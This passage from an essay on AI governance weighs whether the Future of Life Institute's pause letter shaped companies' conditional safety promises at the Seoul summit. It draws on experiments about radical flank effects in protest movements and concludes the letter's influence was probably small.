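The evidence that the letter shaped what companies promised is weaker. The Future of Life Institute quoted OpenAI's phrase "at some point" in the letter, so the idea of a later, conditional limit already existed. METR, Paul Christiano and Anthropic developed it in more detail while people were arguing about a pause, and METR had to clarify that it was not offering conditional policies as a good substitute for one. But the Institute did not propose such policies, and Aguirre criticised the approach two months before Seoul.

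The letter might still have helped by making a conditional promise look moderate. Researchers who study social movements call it a positive radical flank effect when a group with extreme demands or methods makes a milder group more acceptable. *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) tested this effect in two online experiments with 2,772 participants. Each participant read about one activist group, whose aims and methods the researchers varied, and then about a moderate group that was the same for everyone.

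In the second experiment, on climate change, some participants read that the first group had damaged property and thrown stones at cars, while others read that it held peaceful marches. Average support for the moderate group was 73.2 among those who read about the violence and 69.3 among the rest. The effect was small but statistically significant, and the first experiment, on animal rights, found a similar one.

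The researchers also varied the first group's demand. In one version the group wanted to end all fossil fuel use within a year, and in another it wanted to phase fossil fuels out of cars and buildings over 15 years. This difference is much closer to the contrast between an immediate pause and a conditional one, and it had no significant effect on support for the moderate group. The Future of Life Institute made a radical demand but used a conventional method, an open letter. On this evidence, its letter should not have made the Seoul promise look much more reasonable.

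Participants in the experiments read about the two groups in quick succession, and Simpson and colleagues warn that a longer gap might weaken the contrast or even turn people against the moderates. But ministers and executives had fourteen months between the letter and the Seoul summit. They were also professional negotiators with their own interests, whereas the experiments measured the opinions of ordinary people.

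Other researchers disagree about whether the effect exists. *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement* reports no evidence that extreme protests increased support for a more moderate climate group, and finds that they reduced support for climate policies. *They're going too far*, an experiment with 1,407 Austrian adults, found that moderate climate activists gained public support by distancing themselves from radicals. The twelve European members did something similar when they rejected the letter's "more alarmist statements" before making their own proposals. That may have helped them, though the Austrian study compared marches with vandalism rather than one policy with another.

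The letter therefore probably contributed somewhat to the summits and much less to the promise that companies made there. Even its effect on the summits is uncertain, because ChatGPT was spreading quickly and the heads of the leading laboratories soon gave their own public warnings.
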